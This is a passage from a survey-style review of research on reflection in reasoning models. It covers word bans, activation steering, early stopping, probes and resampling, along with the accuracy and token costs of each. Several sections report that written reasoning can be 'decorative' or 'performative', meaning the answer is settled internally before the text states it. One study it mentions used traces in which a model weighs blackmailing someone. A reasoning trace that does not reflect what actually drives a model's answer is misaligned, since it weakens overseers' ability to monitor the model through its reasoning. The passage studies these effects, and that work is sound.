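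Accuracy fell more consistently on questions with images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost 1.8 to 7.3 points on four benchmarks while writing 40 to 60% fewer tokens, and QvQ-72B-Preview lost 0.1 to 4.0 points. Both models lost most on EMMA-mini, where they also scored lowest.

Models can still reflect under NoWait. In one example, Qwen3-32B rejects an invalid root of an equation without using a banned word. The ban also removes "but" and "now" from ordinary reasoning. The results on text therefore show that these models can do without certain words, not that they can do without checking. Skipping the written reasoning altogether did far more harm. When Wang and colleagues used a prompt designed to do that, QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%.

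### Steering away from reflection

Instead of banning words, researchers can change the hidden states that precede them. Yan and colleagues split traces at blank lines and label the steps with keywords. At the first token of each step, they record the vectors that the attention block and the feed-forward block add in every layer. For each block in layer l, the reflection direction is the difference between two averages:

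d_l = (1/|R|) Σ z_l(s) − (1/|N|) Σ z_l(s).

Here z_l(s) is the recorded vector for step s. The first sum runs over the set R of reflective steps, and the second over the set N of all other steps. If the vectors had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) in reflective steps and (1, 0) in the others, the direction would be (2, 1).

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction while the model generates text:

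z_l′ = z_l + λd_l.

A positive λ pushes the model towards reflection and a negative λ pushes it away. With λ = −0.5, the vector (2, 2) would become (1, 1.5).

Earlier steering methods made this change at every token, and the distortion accumulated because each altered token influences all later ones. Yan and colleagues steer only at the boundaries between steps, and a trace of 2,000 tokens may have 10 to 20 of these. When they steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at every token on GSM8K, accuracy dropped sharply once λ went below −0.2 or above 0.3. When they steered only at boundaries, accuracy stayed close to normal over a much wider range, and the number of reflective steps fell steadily as λ became more negative.

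They computed the directions from GSM8K traces and applied them to other tasks as well. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without steering | Less reflection (λ = −0.96) | More reflection (λ = +0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.09% | −1.75 points, 48.5% fewer tokens | +0.16 points, 124.2% more tokens |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.15% | −0.08 points, 43.2% fewer | −0.31 points, 184.7% more |
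| GSM8K | QwQ-32B | 96.50% | −0.14 points, 32.4% fewer | −0.06 points, 51.6% more |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 85.98% | −3.84 points, 31.6% fewer | +0.92 points, 50.4% more |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 91.44% | −2.22 points, 32.2% fewer | +0.42 points, 74.6% more |
| MATH-500 | QwQ-32B | 93.06% | −0.34 points, 20.9% fewer | +0.02 points, 32.8% more |

The paper reports that steering saves up to 43.2% of tokens "while preserving accuracy". That holds for the 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where the loss of 0.08 points is within chance variation, but with the same setting the model lost 2.22 points on MATH-500. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the MATH-500 loss, because the published spread implies a standard error of only about 0.3 points for that difference.

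Pushing the models to reflect more barely helped on these two benchmarks. The largest gain was 0.92 points, and it took 50% more tokens. Reflection therefore seems to have some value on MATH-500, but these models already reflect about as much as is useful.

Results on other tasks also depend on the model. On three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the Llama model lost 1.6 to 7.7 points with λ = −0.96, while the other two models changed by less than one point. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, no model lost accuracy at this setting, and token use fell by 20 to 24%.

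### What steering removes besides reflection

Steering shortens other steps as well as reflective ones. Yan and colleagues counted the tokens in both kinds of step for the distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K.

| Model | Reflective tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 775 → 113 (−85%) | 1,141 → 636 (−44%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 492 → 120 (−76%) | 997 → 660 (−34%) |

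Reflective tokens fell by a much larger percentage than other tokens, but other tokens still account for 43% of the total reduction for the smaller model and 48% for the larger one. An accuracy loss could therefore come from fewer checks, less forward reasoning or both.

The labels also depend on words such as "wait", so they count a recheck without them as ordinary reasoning. Some of the "other" tokens that disappeared were probably the later steps of checks. A steered model might also stop writing "wait" but still check, which would make the cut in reflection look larger than it was. The steering direction may also represent doubt about the answer, in which case steering changes more than the decision to check.

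### Which questions lose accuracy?

Yan and colleagues also sorted the MATH-500 questions by how often the Llama model answered them correctly in ten runs without steering, then compared accuracy at λ = −0.96.

| Group | Questions | Without steering | With steering | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (over 80% right) | 399 | 98.0% | 94.8% (−3.2 points) | 33.2% |
| Medium (50 to 80%) | 41 | 60.0% | 53.2% (−6.8 points) | 26.3% |
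| Hard (under 50%) | 60 | 12.5% | 12.3% (−0.2 points) | 20.0% |

On this reading, reflection matters most on moderately difficult questions and hardly at all on hard ones. That would fit the idea that checking can help most at moderate difficulty, where a model makes errors it can repair. Easy questions still account for about four-fifths of the lost answers because there are so many of them.

However, the grouping distorts these figures through regression to the mean. A question's score over ten runs is partly luck. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least nine out of ten, which would put it in the easy group. When that happens, its average score is 93%. In ten new runs, the model would average 80% again, so accuracy would appear to fall by 13 points even without steering.

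The opposite happens in the hard group. A question with a true success rate of 50% has a 38% chance of scoring below five out of ten. When it does, its average score is 34%, and new runs would raise that by 16 points. This rise could hide a real loss from steering.

If the same ten unsteered runs were used both to sort the questions into groups and as the baseline, as seems likely, the measured loss is too large on easy questions and too small on hard ones. The size of the error depends on how many questions lie near the boundaries between groups, which the table does not show. The error in the medium group is harder to predict because its questions can shift in either direction and there are only 41 of them. The overall loss of 3.84 points is unaffected because it compares all 500 questions without sorting them. Researchers could find out where that loss falls by sorting the questions with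 one set of unsteered runs and using a second set as the baseline.

### Stopping after a candidate answer

Kang and colleagues cut off the reasoning after a candidate answer appeared. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge whether each new sentence contained a candidate answer. In the simplest version, the reasoning ends at the first candidate. A second classifier, also based on Qwen3-1.7B, predicts from the question alone whether the reasoning will contain a correction. If it predicts one, the reasoning model may continue to the third candidate.

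Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point drop is close to the gain found in the earlier count of unrestricted traces, where the text after the first candidate added 3.5 points and took up 29% of the tokens.

The loss and the gain match less closely on AIME 2025, where stopping early lowered the score by 5.8 points although later reflection had added only 2.9. The detector may sometimes mistake an intermediate result for an answer and end the reasoning too soon, and chance could also explain part of the difference.

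With the second classifier, the average loss fell to 2.9 points and the saving fell to 24.5%. More cautious settings saved 12.0% with a loss of one point, and more aggressive ones saved 40.7% with a loss of 8.1 points. The loss of 3.8 points raised the model's error rate from 15.3% to 19.1%, which is about a quarter more wrong answers.

### Suppressing only some checks

Long and colleagues try to remove useless checks without touching useful ones or changes of strategy. They use the collection of about 10,000 past checks that GPT-5 had labelled as necessary or unnecessary. Their method works as follows:

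1. A small classifier reads each sentence and detects when the model begins to recheck an earlier result.
2. A search program takes the text just before that point and finds the 30 past checks whose surrounding text is most similar.
3. If more than 80% of those checks were unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence which says that the result needs no further checking and that the model will proceed.

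The wording of the inserted sentence matters. After a bare "No need to check", the model sometimes continued with "Wait, but let me check" and got into a loop. A sentence stating that the matter was closed and pointing to the next step worked better. The program also waits three steps before it intervenes again.

The table compares this method with early stopping. All figures are for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks.

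| Intervention | Tokens saved | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at first candidate (Kang and colleagues) | 29.9% | −3.8 |
| Stop at first or third candidate | 24.5% | −2.9 |
| Stop at first or third candidate, cautious settings | 12.0% | −1.0 |
| Suppress every detected recheck (Long and colleagues) | 11.4% | −1.4 |
| Suppress only rechecks that look unnecessary | 8.6% | +0.5 |

Long and colleagues argue that early stopping loses more accuracy because it also removes changes of strategy. But early stopping saves far more tokens, and when it saves a similar share, 11 to 12%, it does about as well as suppressing every recheck. The two groups started from different baselines, so only large differences in this table are meaningful.

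In all three models, the selective method did better than suppressing every recheck, which suggests that past checks help predict which new ones are worth making. It is less clear whether the method improves on leaving the model alone. Qwen3-8B gained half a point, which is roughly 11 answers if each setting had about 2,300 attempts, as the published percentages imply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 0.9 points. QwQ-32B gained 0.6 on average, but it rose 4.2 on AIME 2024 and fell 2.9 on AIME 2025, and such swings look like chance. The selective method saved at most 16.8%, less than the 20.3% given in the abstract, which comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH-500.

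Liu and colleagues' study of self-affirmation reflections used a simpler signal, the probability of the word "wait". They found that the first word of a reflection tends to have a lower probability when the reflection merely affirms earlier work, so their method bans "wait" only when its probability is below a threshold such as 0.3. This shortened outputs by 8.4 to 18.7% in five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with nearly the same accuracy. The method needs no collection of past checks, but it will also block some useful reflections, because their first-word probabilities overlap with those of self-affirming ones.

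### Making a model reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested the opposite intervention. After a model had answered a question, they queried it again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% over 320,000 pairs of attempts. The second pass repaired 50,574 wrong answers and lost 23,500 right ones. On crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, with 5,380 repairs and 5,004 losses, and on the sliding-block puzzles it stayed near zero.

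These counts give the share of wrong answers that the second pass repaired and the share of right answers that it lost. For the mathematics results, the two shares are

50,574 / 216,928 ≈ 23.3% and 23,500 / 103,072 ≈ 22.8%.

Wrong answers were therefore about as likely to become right as right answers were to become wrong. Accuracy rose because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. If both rates stayed constant, the cue would have no net effect at an initial accuracy of about 51% and would lower accuracy for a model that started above that.

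The same calculation for two larger models shows that the rates are not universal. All figures are for mathematics.

| Model | First pass right | Second pass right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 37% |

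Qwen2.5-7B started above 50% accuracy and gained six points, because it lost fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.2 points because the cue made it abandon more than a third of its right answers. So the paper's claim that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy" does not hold for all three models.

It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from reconsidering. If the second pass were an independent attempt with the same prompt, repairs and losses would balance on average and accuracy would stay the same, so something about the second pass must have helped Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the protocol has no second pass without the cue for comparison, and it is unclear whether the model could see its first attempt.

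If the model could see its earlier work, the second pass gave it another 750 tokens to finish or build on that work, and a neutral instruction to continue might have helped as much. Otherwise, the cue changed the original prompt, and the model had nothing to reconsider. A fair control would replace the cue with a neutral sentence and keep everything else the same. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other wordings, but all of them suggested that the reasoning was wrong. The missing control matters because another try can help by itself, as it probably did in Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment with trick questions.

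These results also give little evidence about reasoning models that write traces of the usual length, because all three models wrote short ones. When Yan and colleagues pushed models with longer traces towards more reflection, scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose by less than one point.

### Does high entropy show when to intervene?

A cue that corrects some answers and spoils others would be more useful if it appeared only when an answer was likely to be wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested this on a larger set of 464,000 pairs of mathematics attempts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged the token entropy of the first attempt in each pair and separated the fifth with the highest averages from the rest.

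| First attempts | First pass right | Second pass right | Gain, points | Gain expected from constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by entropy | 19.7% | 35.1% | +15.4 | +14.2 |
| Other four-fifths | 35.9% | 41.8% | +5.8 | +6.7 |

The gain was more than twice as large for high-entropy attempts. However, these attempts started out less accurate, so there were more wrong answers to correct and fewer right ones to lose. When the same two rates, 23.3% and 22.8%, are applied to both groups (last column), starting accuracy alone produces almost four-fifths of the difference between the gains. High entropy seems to be more a sign that an attempt is probably wrong than a sign that it will respond unusually well to a cue.

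The paper's regressions give conflicting results on whether entropy predicts a correct second answer after controlling for the problem and the correctness of the first answer. In a small test on 500 problems, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy multiplied the odds of a correct second answer by 2.2 to 2.5, depending on the cue. In the large set it multiplied them by only 1.02, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The figure was 1.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small effect in the opposite direction. The large set covers many training checkpoints and temperatures, while the small test used only the final checkpoint at a low temperature, so the relationship may depend on these conditions.

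A gate can still save computing time without that relationship, because a user does not know in advance which answers are wrong. Using the cue only on the top fifth would require only a fifth of the second passes and give about 3.1 of the 7.7 points that using it everywhere would give.

### Choosing when to continue, switch or stop

High entropy is also limited as a trigger because it doesn't show whether a model is unsure because it is stuck or because it is still making progress. *UPAIR* (Yan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertainty with a measure of progress to treat these cases differently.

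To measure uncertainty, a small second model reads the reasoning so far and assigns probabilities to k candidate answers. Its uncertainty is

U = −(1/k) Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where the sum runs over the candidates. This measures doubt about the answer, so an open choice between "So" and "Then" does not raise it directly. But the doubt belongs to the small model, which may be unsure about a problem that the larger one has solved. To measure progress, UPAIR tracks how far the larger model's hidden states move from one step to the next, and how much the processing in its last layers fluctuates.

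Together, the two signals determine what happens next.

| Uncertainty | Hidden states | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for several steps | Still changing | Healthy | Let the model continue |
| High for several steps | Hardly changing | Stagnant | Prompt a review of the approach, or alter the probabilities of reflective words |
| Low for several steps | Hardly changing | Ready | Stop, if two further conditions hold |

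Stopping requires that the small model's preferred answer has stayed the same and that the larger model has written the marker that ends its reasoning. This is much more cautious than Kang and colleagues' rule, which can end the reasoning as soon as one candidate answer appears.

Yan, Fan and colleagues tested the diagnosis on Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B, using mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. When the models reasoned without interference, the method flagged as stagnant 64.3% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer and 5.4% of those that ended in a right one. Of the flagged traces, 80.3% ended in a wrong answer. It follows that about a quarter of all traces ended in a wrong answer and that the method flagged about a fifth of all traces.

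With so few false alarms, the intervention would raise accuracy if it repaired more than about a quarter of the flagged wrong answers, even if it spoiled every flagged right one. The detection rates may overstate the method's usefulness, though, because they pool easy and hard benchmarks. A signal that mainly detected hard benchmarks would also flag many wrong traces and few right ones, but it would be less useful for choosing between two attempts at questions of similar difficulty.

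With the interventions, accuracy rose by up to 16.67 percentage points and token use fell by up to 29.64%. These are the best results across models and benchmarks, and they may come from different settings. The largest accuracy gain may be due to only a few questions, since five more correct answers on a 30-question AIME paper would raise accuracy by 16.67 points.

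## Does the final answer depend on the reflective steps?

A model can write a correct check and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it, because the attention blocks may draw very little information from the check's tokens. Suppressing reflection shows how a model behaves when it writes fewer checks. To test whether a model uses the checks it does write, researchers alter single steps, cut traces short, or restart them from chosen points.

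### The True Thinking Score

A step can support an answer by supplying a result the answer needs or by backing up a result the model already has. In the duck trace, step 4 works out that 9 eggs are left, and step 6 uses that number to reach $18. The recount in steps 7 and 8 is more like a backup. It would matter only if step 6 were wrong, because the model can otherwise take $18 from step 6. An experiment that alters only the recount will find little effect whether the model treats it as a backup or ignores it.

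Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed the True Thinking Score (TTS) in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* to separate these cases. They call each sentence a step s and everything before it the context C. They make an altered step s′ by shifting the step's numbers up or down by 1 to 3, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers. They alter the numbers in the context the same way to make C′. They then use forced answering, with the cue "The final result is", and record the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full trace.

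necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The invented figures below show how likely two models are to answer $18 after a recount of the eggs. The first model uses the recount as a backup, while the second model's answer does not depend on it.

| Context | Recount | P($18), first model | P($18), second model |
|---|---|---|---|
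| Intact | Intact | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Necessity is near zero for both models, at 0.02 and 0.01. Sufficiency is 0.60 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, so their combined scores are 0.31 and 0.01. Both recounts would have appeared useless in earlier tests that altered a step but left its context intact.

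### How checks score

When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved AIME problems, its steps had an average score of about 0.03, with only 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on a few steps, and they call steps with almost no effect "decorative". But a threshold of 0.7 underrates checks. If the context already supports the answer, a check's necessity is close to zero, so its score can hardly exceed 0.5 even if the model would rely on it completely after an error.

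About 12% of the self-verification steps in the distilled Qwen model's traces scored below 0.005, as did 21% of those in a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model's traces. In one example, the model must find the side of an octagon cut from a 10-inch square. It gets 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.14, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and correctly works out the same value to more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. In other cases, the model followed the check and gave the right answer even though the researchers had corrupted the earlier steps.

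Most self-verification steps therefore had a measurable effect, though it may have been very small. In a further test on the Nemotron model, steps scoring below 0.03 seemed to be used no more than steps scoring zero, so the true shares of unused steps are probably higher than 12% and 21%.

The method can also make a useful check look useless. When a check runs over several sentences, altering the context for the last one also alters the earlier sentences it relies on. And because the model has to answer right after the step, the score for a sentence such as "Let me verify this another way" leaves out the calculation that would have followed. The score measures whether a sentence supplies information for the answer, which is only part of what reflection can do.

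### Removing steps and reviving ignored checks

If low-scoring steps contribute little, removing them should barely affect accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, which shortened traces by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens, and largely kept accuracy. But steps can be scored only once the trace is complete, and by then a low-scoring step may already have influenced the steps that remain. For example, removing "Wait, let me check" afterwards leaves in place whatever the check found. The result therefore shows that the model can answer from the shortened trace, but not that it could have written that trace without the removed steps.

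The researchers also steered the models by adding a direction to every token of a step at one layer. This direction runs from steps scoring zero to steps scoring at least 0.9.

One test used cases where the model gave the right answer despite an altered step. On AMC problems, steering at the best layer made the distilled Qwen model's answer wrong in 55.0% of these cases, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same size. The effect was much weaker for the distilled Llama model (17.6%), where scaling up attention to the step had a larger effect (24.8%). The test counted any wrong answer, so steering may sometimes have disrupted the model without making it use the altered numbers.

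A test on ignored checks mostly avoids that problem. The researchers corrupted the context until the model answered wrongly despite a correct check, then steered the check's tokens. At the best layer, this restored the right answer in about half the cases. Disruption alone would rarely do that, so the model could apparently use these checks but did not by default.

### When the answer is readable before the text gives it

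A check will probably change little if the model has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace:

- An attention probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states so far, with weights it learns in training, and predicts the model's final choice.
- Forced answering makes the model choose at once.
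- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text and reports which answer the first model seems to have chosen, or "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They answered questions from a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start, while the reader model became comparably accurate only later. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that its hidden states already strongly indicate.

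The gap measure is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises over the trace and how fast the reader's does. If the probe's accuracy goes from 85% to 95% and the reader's from 5% to 90%, the slopes over the whole trace are 0.10 and 0.85, so the gap is 0.75.

| Model | MMLU, probe | MMLU, forced answering | GPQA-Diamond, probe | GPQA-Diamond, forced answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
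| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.334 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap almost disappears for R1 but falls by only about half for gpt-oss-120b. A lead that stayed constant throughout the trace would also give zero, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the text and the hidden states match. The reader also had instructions to prefer "N/A" when in doubt, which makes the text look less informative early on.

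A powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. As a control, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and its accuracy stayed near chance (28.2%, against 88.0% for the real probe). This control is weak evidence against that possibility, because even a powerful probe trained on random labels would score near chance on new questions. The forced-answering results are stronger evidence, because they show the same contrast between easy and hard questions without a probe.

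### Text after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump often came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for the gemma model and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often still contained doubts and rechecks, but the forced answer barely changed.

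Scalena and colleagues found that the timing depended more on the model family than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. One likely reason is that Scalena's group excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the easy recall questions on which performative reasoning was clearest.

They also shifted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces to see which part of the text the answer depended on.

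| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, corruption before the jump | Answer unchanged, corruption after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased towards the earlier text. When the researchers corrupted the part before the jump, they removed everything after it, so no later check could correct the errors. When they corrupted the later part, they left the full, correct derivation in place. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier part and keep the later checks, as the sufficiency half of the True Thinking Score does. The later text still has some effect, since altering half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

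Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used nine models and seven benchmarks. At each step, they checked whether the model's hidden states favoured the right answer and whether its text had stated that answer. The two disagreed on 38% of steps, and 58% of these mismatches fell in steps where the internal signal hardly moved. The model's answer never changed during such steps, which is expected because the researchers had selected them for a stable signal. Replacing the text of these steps, a more independent test, changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The steps include ordinary reasoning as well as reflection.

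### Stopping when a probe finds an answer

If later steps rarely change the answer, a probe can be used to stop the reasoning early and save tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, and used that option as the answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 traces to predict whether a forced answer would match the final one. They stopped the reasoning after a set number of positive predictions in a row, then forced an answer.

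| Model and task | Stopping rule | Tokens saved | Share of full accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 95% confidence | 68% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 80% confidence | 50% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | One reading | 39% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | Five readings | 26% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b, ZebraLogic puzzles | Two readings | 6% | 89% |

The savings are large on multiple-choice questions, but a model that started at 90% accuracy and kept 97% of it would still fall to 87.3%. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%, so the probe sometimes stopped the model before it had finished necessary reasoning.

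### Readable but not settled

An example in *Reasoning Theater* shows how an early exit can go wrong. The question is what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicts an option that fits Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90% as R1 goes through the choices. At step 38, R1's text turns to how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switch to another option. Exiting at 90% confidence would have returned an answer that R1 later changed.

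A probe may also pick up something other than the final answer. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain what it needs to produce that name, whether or not it will finally choose that candidate. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate and the final answer and applied them at the same positions. They used artificial puzzles with several possible answers and had Qwen3.5-4B write out its reasoning with its thinking mode off. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Accuracy for the final answer was still at chance 16 tokens before the model wrote its conclusion, and reached 85.7% only at the last token before it.

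The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on 467 MMLU questions. With thinking mode on and a probe that used the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Han and colleagues could not tell whether the model, the task or the type of probe caused the reversal. *Reasoning Theater* used a similar setup, so upcoming words probably don't explain its MMLU results, though they remain a concern for probes that read a single position.

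Forced answering has a related weakness, since even a stable forced answer shows only how the model would answer if interrupted. Scalena and colleagues also warn that the later steps could serve purposes the test cannot detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping it answer follow-up questions.

### Resampling a single sentence

A better way to credit a step for what it sets in motion is to let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These were a right and a wrong attempt at each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence at that point. From the second group they used only those whose new sentence differed in meaning. The importance of the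 original sentence is

D = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)],

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is present, and q(a) is the share when it is replaced. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one of them appears in 80% of continuations with the sentence but 30% without it. Then D = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58. A sentence that makes no difference has a value of zero.

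Sentences that expressed doubt, backtracked or made a plan had high importance, while those that verified earlier work had lower importance. Forced answering on the same traces gave the most weight to calculations, because it measures each step before the model can act on it.

One trace shows why the methods disagree. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first assumes four digits for each 6, which gives 20, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 12 it decides to recheck, and in sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal. The share of continuations that reached the right answer had been falling, but rose sharply with sentence 13. Forced answering didn't detect this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

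In another trace, doubt led to more checking but no correction. The model was counting how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It found 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, and so got 89 instead of 90. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made five later sentences of doubt or checking 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. In one of them, the model rechecked the hundreds place, where its count was already right, and its final answer was wrong.

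Bogdan and colleagues analysed only sentences written before the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed on an answer. This excludes many of the late confirmations that make up most of the reflection in Kang and colleagues' data. The finding that backtracking is highly important therefore applies while the answer is still open. Self-checks, which were less important, might appear even less so if late ones were included.

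Resampling also avoids a problem with edited traces, which contain text the model would not have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that handwritten sentences inserted into traces about whether to blackmail someone had little effect on the decision, while sentences the model had generated at that point could have large effects. In mathematics, however, the model ignored a handwritten insertion in its next sentences only 9% of the time, compared with 32% for a resampled one. Unnatural wording is thus a weaker objection to the mathematics experiments above. *Thought Branches* also found that models often reintroduce an idea after an experimenter removes it. If a check is replaced once, the model may write it again a few sentences later, which can make the check look less important than it is.

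## Do stronger models gain less from reflection?

On a fixed set of questions, stronger models usually gain fewer accuracy points from reflection than weaker ones, largely because they have fewer mistakes to correct. When researchers gave each model questions that it could solve but often got wrong, reflection helped the larger models more.

### Three sizes of one model

Yan and colleagues conclude from their steering experiments that reflection is largely redundant in stronger models. Their cleanest evidence comes from three distilled Qwen models that DeepSeek trained the same way and that differ mainly in size. The table shows the results of steering each model away from reflection on GSM8K.

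| Model | Accuracy without steering | Mild suppression (λ = −0.48) | Strong suppression (λ = −0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 85.90% | −1.01 points, 53.6% fewer tokens | −1.57 points, 60.5% fewer |
| 7 billion | 92.90% | −0.23 points, 34.6% fewer | −0.89 points, 46.9% fewer |
| 14 billion | 95.15% | 0.00 points, 33.1% fewer | −0.08 points, 43.2% fewer |

The larger models reflected almost as often as the smallest one. Without steering, reflective steps made up 23.4%, 23.0% and 19.6% of all steps, from the smallest model to the largest. But the larger models lost less accuracy when reflection was suppressed.

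Yan and colleagues summarize this with an efficiency ratio, the percentage of tokens saved divided by the points of accuracy lost. Under strong suppression it is 39 for the smallest model, 53 for the middle one and 540 for the largest. The 540 means very little because it is based on a loss of 0.08 points, about one question out of 1,319. The model's accuracy varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.25 points, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.1 points. The true change could plausibly be a loss of just under 0.3 points, which would make the ratio about 150, or a small gain, which would make it meaningless. Under mild suppression the loss was zero, so the ratio is infinite.

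The same value of λ also removed more text from the smaller models, so it is fairer to compare settings that saved similar shares of tokens. The smallest model lost 1.01 points while saving 53.6% of tokens, and the middle one lost 0.89 points while saving 46.9%, so their losses were nearly the same relative to the tokens saved. Only the 14-billion-parameter model differed from this pattern.

### Little room for improvement

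A model that would get 98% of questions right without checking can gain at most two percentage points from checking. Some of the remaining "errors" may be faults in the benchmark, which would lower the limit further. Boppana and colleagues tested on a version of MMLU that people had rechecked, and they dropped 420 of its 5,700 questions because of reported errors.

One way to allow for this ceiling is to calculate the share of its errors that a model avoids by reflecting. The next table shows this share, based on the accuracies Yan and colleagues reported. Strong suppression serves as the no-reflection case, although some reflection remained and steering also shortened other reasoning.

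| Model and benchmark | Errors under strong suppression | Errors without steering | Share of errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 15.7% | 14.1% | 10% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion, GSM8K | 8.0% | 7.1% | 11% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion, GSM8K | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion, MATH-500 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 21% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion, MATH-500 | 17.9% | 14.0% | 22% |
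| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 3.6% | 3.5% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 5% |

With reflection, the two smaller Qwen models avoided about the same share of their errors, so the ceiling on accuracy can explain why their gains differed. The 14-billion-parameter model avoided almost no errors on GSM8K but a fifth of them on MATH-500, as much as the weaker Llama model. Reflection still helped the larger Qwen model, but GSM8K was too easy for the benefit to be visible.

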